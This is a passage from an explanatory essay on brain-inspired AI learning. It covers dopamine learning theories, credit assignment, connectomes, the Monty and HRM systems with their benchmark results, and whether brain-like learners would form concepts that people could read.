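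ANCCR predicts this because it updates its backward association only when a reward arrives, but keeps a continuous count of how common rewards and cues are. The association and the counts must cover the same stretch of the past for Bayes' rule to give sensible answers, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each must change the association ten times as much. This scaling failed at the longest interval, an hour, where it predicted that mice would learn in 1.3 trials and they took 3.6. Burke and colleagues also ruled out several simpler explanations. For example, mice given only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned no faster per trial than mice given fifty.

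The TD model they tested did not match the mice's behaviour. With ANCCR's rule for how much to learn from each reward, it came close, but it still needed more training time when the trials were further apart. This suggests that TD learning lacks something, but doesn't show that its error signal is wrong. The result could matter more to a builder than the argument over dopamine, because a machine that learned as much from six examples as from fifty would need far less data.

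The preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) examines forgetting. Animals that have stopped responding to a tone because it no longer brings a reward usually relearn its meaning within a few trials, so the old memory must survive. ANCCR predicts that rewards arriving without the tone would erase that memory. The researchers taught mice that two tones each led to sugar half the time, then played one tone without sugar until the mice ignored it. If the other tone still brought sugar during this phase, the mice later relearned the first as slowly as if it were new, and 40% never relearned it. The mice also relearned slowly when the other tone was paired with sugar days after they had stopped responding to the first. Suppressing the dopamine neurons at the moment of reward protected the memory.

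The best recent evidence for TD learning concerns the circuit that produces the signal. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports work from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, which also produced Qian and colleagues' study. Stimulating certain neurons in the striatum caused a burst of activity in dopamine neurons, then inhibited them after a delay. The delay makes the dopamine neurons subtract what has just happened from what is happening now, which is approximately *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*). This also happened in untrained mice, so the circuit seems to be ready before any learning, as expected if the genome specifies the learning rule. The work had not yet been published in a journal when Mesa described it. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, said it did not "totally rule out" his model, which also involves such a difference. Uchida did not claim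 that all reward learning depends on TD errors, or even on dopamine.

The subtraction now looks fairly secure, but researchers still dispute how much an animal learns from each reward and in what form it stores the result. Most of the evidence comes from the two laboratories with a stake in the answer, and from mice licking for water or sugar while their heads are held still.

Dopamine also carries more than one signal, and some dopamine neurons don't respond to reward errors at all. Marblestone notes in Asterisk that a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the region where the fly learns associations. He takes this as a hint that brains use many training signals, as Byrnes's theory requires. Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton neuroscientist, told Mesa that nobody yet knows how the brain decides what a reward is worth or how different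 areas use the error.

### Assigning credit in the cortex

The value of δ indicates whether things went better or worse than a brain expected, but not which of its trillions of connections should change. Finding those connections is the problem of credit assignment. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, which calculates the direction in which gradient descent should adjust each weight.

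A chain of three neurons shows why real neurons would struggle with it. The input neuron has an activity of 1. Its connection to the middle neuron has a strength of 2, so the middle neuron's activity is 2. The next connection has a strength of 3, so the output is 6. The correct output is 5, so the error is 1.

Backpropagation changes each connection in proportion to how much it affected the error. For the connection next to the output, it multiplies the error by the middle neuron's activity, which gives 2. For the earlier connection, it multiplies the error by the strength of the later connection and by the input, which gives 3. Both connections should therefore become weaker, the earlier one by 1.5 times as much. But it is not obvious how the strength of the later connection, which is 3, could be available at the earlier one. Signals along a neuron's output fibre normally travel in one direction,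 so the brain would need a separate return path whose strengths matched the forward ones and kept matching them as learning changed them.

Timing is also a problem. A standard artificial network first computes its answer, then stops and runs the errors backwards, using stored copies of what every neuron did earlier. A brain has no obvious pause for this, since new sights and sounds keep arriving. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists these separate phases and stored activities among the reasons for doubting that the cortex uses ordinary backpropagation. It proposes a circuit that learns continuously, using dedicated error neurons. Experiments could test the proposal's predictions to distinguish it from other theories.

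Predictive coding is an older idea for avoiding these difficulties. Each layer of neurons predicts the activity of another, and separate neurons represent the difference between the prediction and the actual activity. In most accounts of the cortex, higher areas predict lower ones, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if the predictions in the small chain run from input to output.

Suppose something fixes the output at the correct value, 5. The middle neuron now receives two conflicting demands. The input predicts that its activity should be 2, whereas an output of 5 would require an activity of about 1.67. The network lets the middle neuron's activity, *h*, settle where it makes the total squared mismatch as small as possible:

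½(*h* − 2)² + ½(5 − 3*h*)²

The minimum is at *h* = 1.7, where the mismatch is 1.7 − 2 = −0.3 at the middle neuron and 5 − 5.1 = −0.1 at the output. Each connection changes in proportion to the mismatch at its far end multiplied by the activity at its near end, which gives −0.3 for the earlier connection and −0.17 for the later one. Both get weaker, as they do under backpropagation, but each change depends only on information at that connection's two ends.

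Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that the order in which activity and connections change is a distinct learning principle, which they call prospective configuration. The network first settles into the activity it should have after learning, then adjusts its connections to make that activity more likely next time. Backpropagation changes the connections first, and this produces the new activity.

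In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it can't hear the water because its ear is injured, though it can still smell the fish. Under backpropagation, the missing sound weakens connections that the bear also uses to predict the smell, so on its next visit it expects less salmon. Prospective configuration accounts for this side effect as the network settles, and adjusts other connections so that the bear still expects salmon. In their simulations, this made learning faster in several situations that animals commonly face, such as learning from one example at a time or in a changing environment.

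The support from animals is much less direct. Song and colleagues showed that their principle could reproduce patterns from earlier learning experiments with people and rats, but they did not observe synapses in a living cortex changing according to it. Other experiments have found some of the parts that predictive coding needs. When Georg Keller and colleagues let mice run through a virtual tunnel and then froze the scenery, some neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly to the mismatch between the running and the view. This fits a theory with error neurons, but it doesn't show that their activity determines which connections change.

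Whether this is a problem for someone building brain-like AGI depends on what the brain's learning rule achieves. Millidge, a co-author of the prospective configuration paper, also thinks machine learning has uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. These views are compatible if the brain achieves roughly what backpropagation does by a different method. Engineers could then use backpropagation and ignore the biology. But if the advantage in the bear example holds in large networks, they would be leaving out something that helps animals learn quickly.

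### What wiring maps have delivered

Researchers have also tried to map the brain's connections directly. A map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them is called a connectome. To make one, researchers usually cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and have computers trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the computers' mistakes.

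| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | several thousand |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | about 139,000 | about 50 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, one cubic millimetre (MICrONS) | 2025 | more than 200,000 cells, including some that are not neurons | about 520 million |

Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring for forty years, but they have not produced a simulation that does everything a worm does. Francesco Randi and colleagues found one reason in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They stimulated neurons one at a time in living worms and watched which others responded. The responses often differed from those expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

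The fly's map has been more useful for prediction. Philip Shiu and colleagues, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), simulated more than 125,000 neurons using little besides the wiring and an estimate of whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the ones that make a fly extend its mouthparts. They tested many of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming in real flies, and roughly nine in ten were correct. This is impressive for a model that treats all neurons as simple and identical. But the behaviours are largely innate, and the model's connections never change.

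In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They did not know the properties of the individual cells and synapses, so they estimated them by training the network to detect motion. The result agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies, including studies of the cells that respond to movement in particular directions. This shows that wiring and a task together can reveal a good deal about what neurons do. But the researchers trained the network with backpropagation, which they chose because it works, so the result provides no evidence about how a fly's own brain came to have those properties.

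The MICrONS project measured neural activity as well as wiring. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other, even after allowing for how close together they were. Many learning rules would produce this pattern, including the old idea that neurons that fire together strengthen their connections. Some innate rules for brain development might also produce it.

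All connectomes have this limitation. In the notation of the household robot, where *M*′ = *L*(*M*, *e*), a connectome is a partial record of *M* at a single moment, and making it requires killing the animal. To work out *L*, a researcher would need to know *M* before and after an experience, as well as the experience *e* itself. Different learning procedures can produce the same *M*.

A map can still narrow the possibilities. If a theory requires error neurons with inputs from two particular layers, anatomists can look for them. A map can also complement other methods, as it did in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning smells. When an odour activates certain neurons there and dopamine arrives in the same compartment, those neurons' connections to the neurons that drive the fly's behaviour weaken. Physiologists found this rule by delivering odours and dopamine and measuring the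 synapses afterwards. The map then showed which compartments receive which dopamine signals, and therefore where the rule applies.

Larger maps will take time and money. A whole mouse brain has about 500 times the volume of the MICrONS sample, and a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping one would cost roughly $7 billion to $22 billion, largely because of the human proofreading. Laboratories such as E11 Bio are trying to reduce the need for proofreading by giving each neuron a molecular barcode, so that computers make fewer mistakes. Marblestone thinks that testing Byrnes's theory properly would require "brain mapping megaprojects" and new research groups, which would probably take more than a few years to produce results. If finding the cortex's algorithm requires such maps, the early end of Byrnes's 5-to-25-year range is hard to believe. Byrnes, however,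 expects people to find the algorithm without a complete map.

### The microprocessor experiment

Better data might not be enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, as it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They knew every connection between the transistors and could record the state of each one at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

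One of their methods copied studies of brain damage. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only some of the games, because they carry out basic operations that one game needs at startup and another does not. A researcher who saw only these results might have concluded that the chip contained Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, although these had no special role in producing the picture. They then looked for patterns in the activity of the whole chip, using several methods. The analyses revealed real regularities, but nobody could have used them to reconstruct how the chip processes information.

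This is a serious warning for anyone who hopes to understand an adult brain by collecting more recordings. It applies less clearly to the search for a learning algorithm, because the 6502 doesn't learn. The chip's circuits and program determine everything it can do, and there is no simpler procedure behind them. A brain that learns from scratch has such a procedure, and a neuroscientist could in principle find it by measuring how synapses change, without working out what most of them represent, as the physiologists did with the fly.

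But the researcher would still have to identify the procedure using the kinds of methods that failed on the chip, and with far poorer access to the cortex than Jonas and Kording had to their transistors. Dopamine is an encouraging precedent, since Schultz and colleagues recognised TD learning from the firing of individual neurons without a map of the circuit. But they could compare the firing with an equation from computer science, and nearly thirty years later researchers still disagree about how well it fits. A comparable equation for the cortex may not exist yet.

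## Have AI systems copied from the brain performed well?

Engineers have borrowed from the brain for decades without knowing the cortex's whole learning algorithm. Several of the resulting systems worked very well, but it is much harder to find one that worked well because of the part that came from the brain.

### Early borrowings

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge in one exact place, while others respond to it anywhere within a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a program, the neocognitron, from alternating layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell. Convolutional networks kept this layout and became the standard way to recognise images. But engineers trained them with backpropagation, which did not come from neuroscience, and the networks overtook other methods only once large collections of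 labelled pictures and fast graphics chips were available.

DeepMind's 2013 Atari agent learned to play video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Marblestone, in Asterisk, calls it partly a digital echo of dopamine-based learning and of hippocampal replay, in which the brain rehearses past experiences. The agent stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them. This makes engineering sense regardless of how the hippocampus works, because consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already described this technique, called experience replay, in 1992, and as with TD learning, nobody had to extract the idea from a brain.

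### The bitter lesson

Marblestone writes that by around 2020, many AI researchers had accepted Richard Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that simple, general methods with a lot of computation and data had worked better than hand-designed details, whether or not those details came from the brain. The transformer, which draws little on neuroscience, kept improving as companies made it larger.

Image recognition is an example. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related. The vision transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2020, cuts a picture into patches and has to learn most of the relations between them. The built-in assumption helped most when data were scarce. With about a million training images, the vision transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with hundreds of millions it did as well or better.

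One reply is that a learning rule is itself a general method. It contains no facts about edges or cats, and it can use extra data and computation as well as any other method. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto developed TD learning partly from psychologists' theories of how animals learn, and it isn't usually regarded as hand-built detail. Byrnes expects the cortex's algorithm to be similarly general, so copying it would arguably follow Sutton's advice.

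I find this reply convincing, but it doesn't show that the cortex's rule is better than backpropagation, which is also general. It also applies to only some kinds of borrowing from the brain. An engineer who copies the brain's division into regions, or the speeds at which those regions work, is adding design detail and needs to show that it helps.

### Monty

Monty is an open-source system from the Thousand Brains Project, a research group in California. It is based on the group's Thousand Brains Theory, which extends Vernon Mountcastle's idea of cortical uniformity. According to the theory, each column of the cortex learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with how its sensor has moved. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) contains the first published measurements of Monty's performance.

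Monty's counterpart to a column is a learning module. Its sensor covers only a small patch of an object at a time, and reports where the patch is, which way the surface faces, how it curves and what colour it is. For each new object, the module sets up a reference frame, which is a three-dimensional coordinate system attached to the object. As the sensor moves around, the module stores a list of points:

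(*x*₁, *R*₁, *n*₁), (*x*₂, *R*₂, *n*₂), …

Here *x* is a location on the object, *R* is the orientation of the surface there, and *n* stands for other features such as colour. Learning means adding points to the list. It takes a single exposure and doesn't change the models of other objects. Leadholm and colleagues describe this as the simplest form of Hebbian learning, in which things that are active together become associated.

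To recognise an object, the module keeps many hypotheses, each with a score. A hypothesis specifies an object, its rotation *Q*, and the sensor's location *x* on it. When the sensor makes a movement *v*, the module updates the location in each hypothesis:

*x*′ = *x* + *Q*⁻¹*v*

The term *Q*⁻¹*v* converts a movement through the room into a movement across the object, since a movement to the right may run from front to back on a mug that has been turned. Suppose the sensor starts on a curved red wall, which could belong to a mug or a soup can, and moves five centimetres. Under one hypothesis it should be on a mug's handle, and under another it should be on the side of a can. The module compares the new reading with the points stored near each predicted location. A matching shape raises a hypothesis's score and a mismatch lowers it. Colour can raise the score but never lower it, because a mug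 can be any colour.

Several modules with separate sensors can share their hypotheses by voting, and each vote takes into account the distance between the sensors. If one module's leading hypothesis puts its sensor on the rim of a mug, it can calculate that the other sensor should be on the handle, and its vote supports only the other module's hypotheses that place it there. Two modules therefore don't reach agreement merely because each has found something that occurs on mugs. In the experiments, voting greatly reduced the number of movements Monty needed, with about the same accuracy.

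Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator with 77 household objects. During training, they showed it each object from 14 angles and supplied the object's name and orientation.

| Test | Correct names | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar angles | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar angles, noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New angles, noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
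| New angles, noisy sensors, every object the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty also needed few examples. After one view of each object, it correctly named about 50% of them from new angles, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer that started with random weights and 1.3% for guessing. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. A transformer that had already trained on 14 million other images learned the names about as quickly as Monty, but was worse at judging rotation.

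The researchers then taught the systems the objects one at a time, without returning to earlier ones. Monty's accuracy declined only slightly over all 77 objects, whereas the pre-trained transformer forgot old objects as it learned new ones. If its owners bought a new kettle, the household robot would need to learn to recognize it without forgetting the objects it already knew.

However, the comparison favours Monty in some ways. Its programmers built in the geometry of rotation and movement, while the transformer had to learn geometry from pictures. This is sensible engineering, but it is also the kind of built-in knowledge that the bitter lesson is about. In the forgetting test, the transformer did not use experience replay, a common remedy in which a network rehearses stored examples. Monty also gives every object its own reference frame, so recognition takes more computation as it learns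 more objects. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty ended up with only about 4 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 86 million, and that an earlier, similar model resisted forgetting even with a fixed capacity.

It is also unclear how much of Monty's performance is due to the theory of the cortex. Roboticists had already treated object recognition as the problem of working out where a sensor is on a known shape, and Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. They measured the effects of voting and of Monty's strategies for moving, but they did not separate the contribution of reference frames from that of Hebbian learning. So far they have tested only single, stationary objects, so although Monty can learn the robot's mug, nobody has shown that it can learn something that moves, such as the cat.

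### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) allows a more direct test, because other researchers have studied its components. Wang, Li and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, introduced it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). They based it on the observation that higher areas of the cortex work slowly and guide faster, lower areas.

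HRM has a slow module with internal state *z*_H and a fast module with internal state *z*_L. Given a puzzle *x*, the fast module updates several times:

*z*_L ← *f*_L(*z*_L, *z*_H, *x*)

The slow module then updates once, using the result:

*z*_H ← *f*_H(*z*_H, *z*_L)

With two fast updates per cycle and two cycles, the order is fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow, and the model then reads its answer from *z*_H. An outer loop repeats this sequence up to 16 times, with each new pass starting from the states the previous pass produced. During training, the model receives a correction after every pass and also learns when to stop.

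Both modules are made of ordinary transformer blocks. Training a recurrent network usually means sending errors back through every earlier step, but HRM sends them only through the last update of each module. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues consider it more plausible for a brain. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that diffusion models, which generate images, are trained in much the same way. They add that the brain would still need some way to assign credit within each module.

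Wang and colleagues reported that HRM, with 27 million parameters, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. In this test, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. HRM trained on only about 1,000 examples, with no earlier training on text. It also solved very hard Sudoku puzzles and large mazes on which the language models in the comparison scored zero.

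ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, retested HRM on puzzles that are not available online. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, it reports a score of 32%, which it calls impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with a plain transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system. The transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning, even though HRM used more computation.

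The outer loop made a much larger difference. One extra pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from the extra passes during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

These results help explain why Wang and colleagues found that HRM more than doubled the score of a plain transformer. They changed the architecture and added the adaptive loop at the same time, so their comparison could not separate their effects.

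Other experiments support this. Ge and colleagues removed the slow module and doubled the size of the fast one. The simplified model performed as well or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that networks without repeated refinement did badly at Sudoku, but that a repeated transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM. They also found that the modules did not consistently function as planner and worker. In Sudoku, the developing solution was mainly in the slow module, but in mazes the intermediate path was in the fast module. The Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with about 7 million parameters, has since reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize.

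Wang and colleagues list recurrent connections among their inspirations, so the brain may also have led them to the useful idea of repetition. But engineers already had that idea, since the earlier Universal Transformer combined a repeated transformer with a learned stopping rule. The hierarchy that made HRM distinctive added little on these puzzles.

The claim about data also needs qualification. HRM learned a lot from a thousand examples, but it did not learn a general ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles. It trained on the example pairs, but not the test answers, from the puzzles it would later be tested on, and on up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. When ARC Prize trained it only on the puzzles in the evaluation set, it scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. HRM identifies each puzzle by a label learned in training, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without more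 training.

### A language model on the same plan

Sapient applied the design to language in *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a billion-parameter model on 40 billion unique tokens, or pieces of text, for about $1,500. They reported results competitive with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had used roughly 100 to 900 times as many tokens.

They also changed how the model trained. It learned only from pairs of instructions and responses, and it had to predict only the responses. It could also look at the whole instruction at once, instead of reading it strictly from left to right. The researchers added these changes one at a time while keeping the amount of training computation equal:

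| Model and training | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, predicting all the text | 40.6% | 48.4% | 35.4% |
| Transformer, predicting only responses | 47.7% | 69.8% | 47.0% |
| The same, with the whole instruction visible | 53.2% | 75.1% | 48.4% |
| HRM, with both training changes | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% |

On MMLU, the training changes added 12.6 of the 20.2 points gained, and switching to HRM then added the other 7.6. Switching to HRM without the training changes added only 3.1 points, so the split depends on which change is made first. A plain transformer achieved much of the data efficiency by training on the same kind of material. Instruction-and-response pairs also resemble the tests more closely than ordinary web pages do. If larger models wrote some of the responses, as they often do in public collections, the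 token count doesn't include the data used to train those models.

The architecture does seem to help here. On DROP, a reading test, HRM scored 82.2%, compared with 79.9% and 76.2% for two other designs that reuse their layers, and 77.0% for a deeper transformer with three times as many parameters. All four used about the same amount of computation in training. This is better evidence for the hierarchy than the puzzle results, but it comes from the company that developed HRM.

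### Comparison with the leading models of late 2026

Mainstream models are far ahead in final performance. ARC Prize has verified scores on ARC-AGI-1 of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 a puzzle, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. HRM scored 32% at $1.48 a puzzle. That figure includes the cost of training HRM, whereas Gemini's price per puzzle does not show what Google spent on training. HRM-Text's 60.7% on MMLU is well below the 86% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023. The leading laboratories do not usually report results on the set of household objects used to test Monty.

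The smaller systems need less data in total, but a large language model, once trained, can need less for each new task. It can often infer a new ARC rule from the two or three examples in its prompt, whereas HRM has to train on them. HRM-Text's 40 billion training tokens are still hundreds of times more language than a child hears in ten years.

None of these studies measured energy. Leadholm and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, and estimated that training the pre-trained vision transformer took about 528 million times as many as training Monty. Nearly all of the transformer's operations went into pre-training on 14 million images, and engineers can reuse the pre-trained model for many other tasks. The number of operations is also only a rough guide to energy use, because moving data around a chip takes energy too. HRM-Text trained for 1.9 days on 16 graphics processors. If each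 drew 700 watts, the run used about 500 kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling or earlier experiments.

Monty's clearest advantage is its ability to keep learning. Marblestone writes that no current AI can learn fully continuously, since a language model's knowledge is fixed after training. Developers can give such a model notes or a longer prompt, but these do not change its weights. HRM and HRM-Text don't solve this problem either. Monty avoids most forgetting with a limited set of objects, which is encouraging but far from learning a household's routines.

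These systems are not a strong test of Byrnes's view, because nobody has yet implemented the cortex's learning algorithm in a machine. HRM still learns by backpropagation, and Monty's Hebbian rule is far simpler than anything Byrnes has in mind. So their limitations are only weak evidence against brain-like AGI, and their successes are only weak evidence that copying more of the brain would work better.

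### What a controlled test would have to hold fixed

A fair test would replace one part copied from the brain with an ordinary alternative and keep everything else the same. For Monty, researchers could keep the reference frames but replace Hebbian storage with a network trained by backpropagation, then restore the Hebbian storage and remove the reference frames. For HRM, they could replace the slow and fast modules with a single module that repeats equally often.

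Both versions would need the same training data (including any pre-training, altered copies and extra labels such as an object's orientation), the same training objective, and the same computation in training and in use. ARC Prize's comparison shows that matching the number of parameters is not enough. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists other influences on the scores of puzzle-solving models, including puzzle labels, majority voting among several answers and extra adaptation at test time. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) raises the same difficulty about the Tiny Recursive Model. Researchers should also spend equal effort tuning each version, and test both on problems that neither they nor the models have seen.

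To compare continual learning, the brain-like system and the conventional network should receive the same experiences in the same order and have the same amount of memory, which the conventional network could use for replay. Researchers would need to measure energy use separately on real hardware and repeat the comparison at several sizes. If the bitter lesson applies, the benefit of built-in detail should shrink as data and computation increase, but a better learning rule could keep its advantage.

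## Would a brain-like learner form concepts that people can read?

Forch's hope for a readable world model depends on three assumptions. A machine that learns under the same pressures as a brain should form similar concepts. People should recognise those concepts more easily than strange ones. Once they recognise a concept, they can check what the machine does with it, as the technician does with the robot's concept of a cat. There is good evidence that machines can form concepts similar to people's. There is much less evidence that people can recognise those concepts inside the machine, and almost none about checking what a large system does with them.

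### Neurons that respond to one person

Evidence from the human brain is somewhat encouraging. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings from people with epilepsy. Doctors had placed electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobes, a region that includes the hippocampus, to find where their seizures began. While the patients looked at pictures, one neuron responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else. Another responded to Halle Berry in photographs, in a drawing and dressed as Catwoman, and also to her written name. Neuroscientists call these concept cells. If a brain-like AI had similar units, the technician might find one for the cat.

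But the accuracy of a concept cell's label depends on which pictures the researchers show. Quian Quiroga's team had time to show about a hundred per session, and the Aniston neuron later turned out to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Fewer than one in seven of the units they recorded (a unit is a neuron or a few neurons close together) responded to any picture. The others may also have represented something, but nobody identified it.

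### Why a neuron might have only one job

A neuron's firing rate cannot go below zero, and firing uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) showed that under certain conditions these two constraints favour neurons that each represent a single feature.

Suppose the household robot uses two neurons to represent a glass. Let *e*₁ be how full the glass is and *e*₂ how far it stands from the edge of the table, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Each neuron needs a baseline activity, *b*, high enough that its activity never falls below zero.

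| Code | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Baseline each neuron needs | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | *e*₁ + *b* | *e*₂ + *b* | 1 | 2.67 |
| Mixed | 0.8*e*₁ − 0.6*e*₂ + *b* | 0.6*e*₁ + 0.8*e*₂ + *b* | 1.4 | 4.59 |

Energy here means the sum of the two neurons' average squared activities when all values of *e*₁ and *e*₂ are equally likely. Both codes carry the same information. But an empty glass far from the edge would push the first mixed neuron's activity down to −1.4, so that neuron needs a higher baseline, and the mixed code uses about 70% more energy.

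Whittington and colleagues assumed that the features vary independently. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found that the extreme combinations matter most. If the robot never sees an empty glass far from the edge, the mixed neuron can have a lower baseline. When the features are otherwise uncorrelated, mixing them uses less energy than separating them once the square of that baseline falls below 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In one of their experiments, removing a single data point turned a separate code into a mixed one. Two robots with the same learning algorithm could therefore develop differently organised neurons because only one of them sees empty glasses far from the edge.

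Recordings from rodents fit this account. Grid cells represent an animal's location, and other cells represent its position relative to objects. In some experiments but not others, the grid cells' firing patterns warp towards places where the animal finds rewards. Whittington and colleagues point out that in the experiment with warping, the animals repeatedly ran the same routes between rewards, so location and reward no longer varied freely.

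In a later correction, Whittington and colleagues explain that one of their theorems holds only if each neuron's activity is a linear function of the features, as it is in the table. Their counterexample uses pairs of neurons, one active when a mixture of the features is positive and the other when it is negative. Neither neuron needs a baseline, and the code uses half the energy of the best linear one. Using a pair for each separate feature would take exactly as much energy, so in this example minimizing energy does not favor keeping features separate. Real neurons are not linear. In the simulations of nonlinear networks, the later layers still tended to separate the features while the earlier ones mixed them, but no theorem guarantees this.

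The argument also concerns which arrangement uses the least energy, so it holds however a brain learns, and the simulated networks found that arrangement through standard training. Dorrell and colleagues note that machine learning already has common counterparts to both constraints, namely activation functions that never go negative and a penalty on large weights. Engineers who want separate features can therefore add the constraints to an ordinary network without knowing how the cortex learns.

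### Why brains also mix features

Some tasks are easier with mixed neurons. Imagine a staircase light with a switch at each end, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Let *A* and *B* be 1 when their switches are up and 0 when they are down. No weighted sum of *A* and *B* gives the right answer in all four cases. If another neuron responds only when both switches are up, its activity is *AB*, and

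light = *A* + *B* − 2*AB*

is correct every time. Neurons that respond to combinations let the next neuron solve the problem by simple addition.

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found many neurons of this kind in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of pictures. The neurons' activity showed fewer different combinations when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the mixing was useful. This is a problem for anyone inspecting a brain-like AI, because the prefrontal cortex is heavily involved in planning, and an AI's plans are what people most want to read. But it is unclear how general the finding is. Whittington and colleagues suggest that mixing may be typical of animals trained for a long time on a few kinds of trial, which can treat each trial as a repeat of an earlier one. If an animal has to deal with new combinations, separate features may serve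 it better.

A person can sometimes recover a feature from the combined activity of many mixed neurons, but usually only if they know which feature to look for. Someone who finds a concept cell can start from the cell and work out which concept it responds to.

### Comparing human and machine judgments

Researchers often compare human and machine concepts by asking for the odd one out of three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car, the example in *VICE* (2022). A person decides which two are most alike, and the third is the odd one out. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the THINGS database contains 4.7 million such judgments by 12,340 people about 1,854 everyday objects. A network represents each picture as a list of numbers. To get its answer, researchers multiply the lists for each pair entry by entry and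 add up the products. The pair with the highest total counts as the most alike. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected new judgments from 473 people and compared them with those of several vision networks. The judgments covered three levels of abstraction, from broad groupings to distinctions within a category. The researchers then fitted a "teacher" network to the human judgments in THINGS, used it to generate judgments for a much larger set of photographs, and trained the other networks to reproduce its judgments.

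| Type of comparison | Networks before adjustment | Networks after adjustment | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks could score higher than people because the test compared each answer with the majority's, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

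Before the adjustment, the networks already separated familiar categories much as people do, but they lacked people's broader groupings. One network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, colour or background. After the adjustment, it placed them near other animals. The adjustment changed only what the networks had learned, and none of them learned as a brain does. Networks trained on Ecoset, a collection of pictures meant to resemble what people encounter in life, matched human judgments very poorly. Human answers improved the match more than a more natural selection of pictures did.

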